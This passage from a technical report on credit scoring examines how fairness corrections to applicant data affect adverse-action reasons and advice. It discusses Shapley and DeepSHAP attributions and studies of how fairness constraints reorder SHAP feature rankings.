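Suppose the applicant in group A asks what she needs to do to get the loan. A credit officer looks up the reference and tells her to pay down her card and earn $3,500 a month. She does both. She regains 8 points for card use, but the bank corrects her new income to $3,000, so she regains only 5 points for income. She scores 55 and the bank refuses her again. She needed to earn $4,000 a month, while an applicant in group B with the same card use would have needed only $3,000.

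Advice should therefore be in original units, and the bank should test it by running the changed file through the transformation:

1. Start with her original file and change only things she can change.
2. Change linked entries together. Paying down a card lowers both the balance and the share of the limit in use, so Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and use as one block.
3. Run the changed file through T and then through f.
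4. Tell her the smallest changes that would lead to approval, and how long the advice is valid, since the bank may update the transformation.

Under quantile repair, the same pay rise can also increase corrected income by different amounts in different groups. In the earlier example with differently shaped income distributions, a rise from $3,000 to $3,500 adds $625 of corrected income in group A and $750 in group B, which is 6.25 and 7.5 points on this scorecard. Two colleagues in different groups could both follow the bank's advice and get the same rise, yet see different results.

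The effects of learned transformations are harder to predict. A pay rise may change the corrections to other columns, and could lower the score if the network doesn't keep people in the same order. The bank can't work out these effects from the scorecard, so it has to test complete files.

A list of principal reasons may not be good advice, even with uncorrected data. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet reducing card use alone would remove all 4, more than fixing either named problem would. If the card entry was a mistake, the letter would also give her no reason to check it.

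Ranking factors by what would happen if the applicant fixed each one alone has the opposite weakness. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the list. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that avoids both weaknesses. A bank can avoid some of the conflict by using the letter to list the reasons for the refusal and a separate sheet to give advice that it has tested.

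### Tracing a hidden code back to the original columns

With a hidden code, only an explanation of the whole chain can produce reasons that an applicant would understand. Chen and colleagues' method, DeepSHAP, works backwards through the chain. It first divides the lost points among the dimensions of the code, and then divides each dimension's points among the original columns:

points for a column = points lost through the dimension × (column's effect on the dimension / total change in the dimension)

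Suppose dimension 7 lowers an applicant's score by 12 points because her value is 0.6 higher than the reference value. Her short credit history accounts for 0.4 of that difference and her missed payments for 0.2, so the method assigns 8 points to credit history and 4 to missed payments. It then adds up each column's points across all dimensions, and the column totals sum to the gap between her score and the reference score.

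Different companies can each do part of this calculation without sharing their models. A credit bureau that sells a hidden code could take the bank's points for each dimension and return points for the original columns, provided the bureau and the bank use the same reference applicants. In tests on the home-equity data, DeepSHAP identified influential columns about as well as the best general-purpose tools and was several orders of magnitude faster.

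It is still an approximation, and Chen and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee some of the properties that make exact Shapley values attractive. They suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may suit high-stakes decisions better. A bank that owns both T and f can often do the exact calculation. Sudjianto and Burakov sorted their columns into six blocks, which required 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant; ten blocks would require 1,024. The bank would then have to work out which entry in a block to name, since "revolving credit" could mean a high balance or a low limit.

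Even exact attribution shows only which original entries moved the score relative to the chosen reference. A validator who wants to know why a short credit history raises dimension 7 of the representation still has to study the encoder.

The original column may not mean much either. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) combines loan applicants' data into a composite predictor to protect their privacy, then uses SHAP to trace that predictor back to the original columns. In one test on data from the lender Home Credit, low values of EXT_SOURCE_3, a score from an unnamed outside source, raised the predicted risk of default. A letter that cited this score would name a real input, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it.

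### Whether the reasons survive a fairness intervention

Making a model fairer can change the reasons for its decisions, and complex models seem to be affected most. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) trained four kinds of model on three datasets, with and without a constraint that narrowed racial differences in error rates. They ranked the columns by average SHAP value and measured the correlation between the rankings with and without the constraint. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

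| Model | Urinary infections in children, 7 columns | COMPAS, 9 columns | Bleeding risk, 210 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

With seven columns, the correlation is 0.61 if the most important column falls to fifth place and the bottom two swap. The changes also differed by race. For the random forest on COMPAS, the correlation was 0.72 for Black defendants and 0.87 for everyone else.

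The lowest figure in the table is less informative than it looks because, after the constraint, the neural network for urinary infections detected only about 1% of cases, down from 53%, so nobody would have used it. Anderson and Visweswaran also did not report how much retraining each model without the constraint would have changed the rankings. Hall and colleagues point out that updating a model with new data can by itself change the explanation a consumer receives.

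Reasons can also change when the decisions hardly change. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, retrained a model on the Adult data so that sex had no direct influence on its predictions. The new model made the same prediction for more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. Sex disappeared from the explanation, while marital status and relationship became more important. The explanation was accurate, since the model no longer used sex itself, but it did not mean that the decisions were fairer.

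Begley and colleagues propose a way to track such changes. They leave the original model unchanged and train a separate correction to its output, as in the score correction described earlier. Each column's contributions to the original model and to the correction therefore add up to its contribution to the fair model, so the bank can see which reasons come from predicted risk and which from the fairness adjustment. When they aimed for demographic parity, the corrected model was at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate than a fair model trained from scratch on the Adult data, and up to 1.4 points less accurate on COMPAS.

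Neither study tested corrected columns or the reasons in individual letters, but a bank can test both on its own past refusals. It should generate each applicant's reasons with and without the transformation, using the same reference applicants, and count how often the leading reason changes. It should then retrain the transformation on a new sample of customers and count the changes that retraining causes. If adding the transformation changes the leading reason for 20% of applicants, and retraining changes it for nearly as many, the letters depend too much on which customers were in the training data.
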